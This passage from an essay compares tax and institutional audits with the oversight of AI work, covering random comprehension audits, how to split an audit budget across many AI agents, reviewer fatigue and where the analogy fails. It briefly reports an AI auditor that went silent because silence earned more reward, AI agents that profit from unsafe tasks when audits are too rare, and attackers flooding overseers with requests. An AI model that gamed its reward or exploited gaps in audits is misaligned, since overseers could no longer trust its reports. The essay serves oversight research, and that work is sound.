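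The audits directly stop only the work they examine. If a company produced 500 pieces of work in three months and its staff didn't understand 125 of them, 17 random audits would catch about four of those. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from deterrence. The evidence from taxpayers is more relevant here, because the people subject to audit can worry about being next. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

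They also found signs that human review is becoming less thorough. They studied code changes at 224 organisations that publish AI software, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for those changes and to 36% for changes made with AI. Fewer comments don't prove less understanding, and companies that keep their code private may work differently.

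Audits of AI training would share the weaknesses of audits elsewhere. An auditor who depends on the audited company for income or access has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour mandatory external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Auditors may also hesitate to report a failure that could delay an expensive release. Staff could also fully understand a dangerous change and still release it.

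Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that if nobody failed, it could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect misunderstanding. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, but their agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right, since the same fluent but bluffed answers might fool both. A better check would be to include a few teams who had only read about the work they claim to have done, and see whether the auditors notice.

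### Dividing audits among many agents

Companies increasingly run many AI agents at once, and the people who oversee them must decide which to check. Auditing every agent equally often is simple but can waste audits. Suppose five agents would each gain 4 points by completing an unsafe task, and five others would each gain 1 point. An agent loses 20 points if an audit finds that it completed the task, and the overseer can audit 1.5 agents per round on average.

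| Rule | Audit probability, high-gain agents | Expected loss | Audit probability, low-gain agents | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15% | 3.0 | 15% | 3.0 |
| In proportion to the gain | 24% | 4.8 | 6% | 1.2 |

With equal shares, the first five of the ten agents still gain from doing the unsafe task, while with proportional shares and the same audit budget, none do. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) uses a similar principle for coalitions of simulated agents. It sets audit probabilities to make the smallest ratio of deterrence to benefit as large as possible, then spreads any remaining budget evenly. It compares this method with uniform audits on the same budget, for budgets from half to eight times a reference amount. An overseer of real agents would have to estimate both their gains and which of them act together, and a wrong estimate would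 leave some group with too few audits.

Another reason to audit an agent, besides deterrence, is to catch bad work. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) distinguishes a firm that gains only when people stop cheating from one that also gains from catching those who continue. If a group of agents runs on a fixed model that doesn't react to audits, the first kind of firm would never audit that group, while the second might audit it often to stop bad work from going out. Most companies that use AI agents probably resemble the second kind.

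Position also matters, because agents pass work to each other. If one agent summarises a contract for 20 others, an error in the summary can spoil all their work. *BRA-Audit* (2026) therefore directs audits to agents whose output reaches many others and to those that have not been audited for a long time. Its auditor is another model, so it may miss the same errors the agents miss. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) studies the related problem of where to place a few strong, expensive correctors in a network of cheap, unreliable agents.

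Another limit is that human auditors become less accurate when they have too much to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people too many cases can reduce safety, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with requests.

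Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the bad actions in the cases she reads when she reads 50 a day, but only 40% when she reads 200. If the riskiest 50 cases include eight of the day's ten bad actions and the riskiest 200 include all ten, she catches an average of 6.4 by reading 50 cases and 4 by reading 200. The best number of cases to read therefore depends on how quickly her attention fades as she reads more, which a company can measure by planting known errors on busy and quiet days.

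### Is the analogy worth having?

The best argument for the comparison is that sampling theory doesn't depend on who made the items. A random sample of a model's answers supports the same calculations as a random sample of tax returns. Even poor information about risk is also useful. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the models' confidence scores were unreliable, but grouping answers by those scores and auditing some from each group still gave estimates of overall accuracy with little bias.

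Several institutional failures have also appeared in AI training, even though models lack the human motives behind them. An AI auditor stopped objecting when staying silent earned a higher reward, and AI judges, like radiologists, make some of the same errors as one another. This suggests that such failures come partly from the rules, not only from human nature, so a developer who knows the older cases can look for the same failures early.

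Critics can object that the parallels are too easy to find. Random checks worked in Rajasthan and did little in Gujarat, so either result in a training experiment would have a precedent, and the parallels can't predict which one will occur. Developers can still use them to decide what to measure, such as the size of the penalty relative to the gain, but they have to run the experiment to learn the result.

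Institutions also get later evidence of what their checks missed, which AI developers may lack. A missed cancer often causes symptoms within a few years, and a faulty part breaks. A subtle error in a piece of research may never become so clear, and models may change too quickly for developers to wait until it does. Unlike most taxpayers, a future model might also understand its work better than the people auditing it. In that case, more audits by the same experts would add little, and calling the checks "audits" could give the public more confidence than they justify.

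The comparison can also lead developers to check less than they could. Tax agencies accept rare, single audits because the law and their budgets leave them little choice. A developer who copies them gives up the chance to record everything a model does, test it thousands of times and return to an earlier version when something goes wrong.
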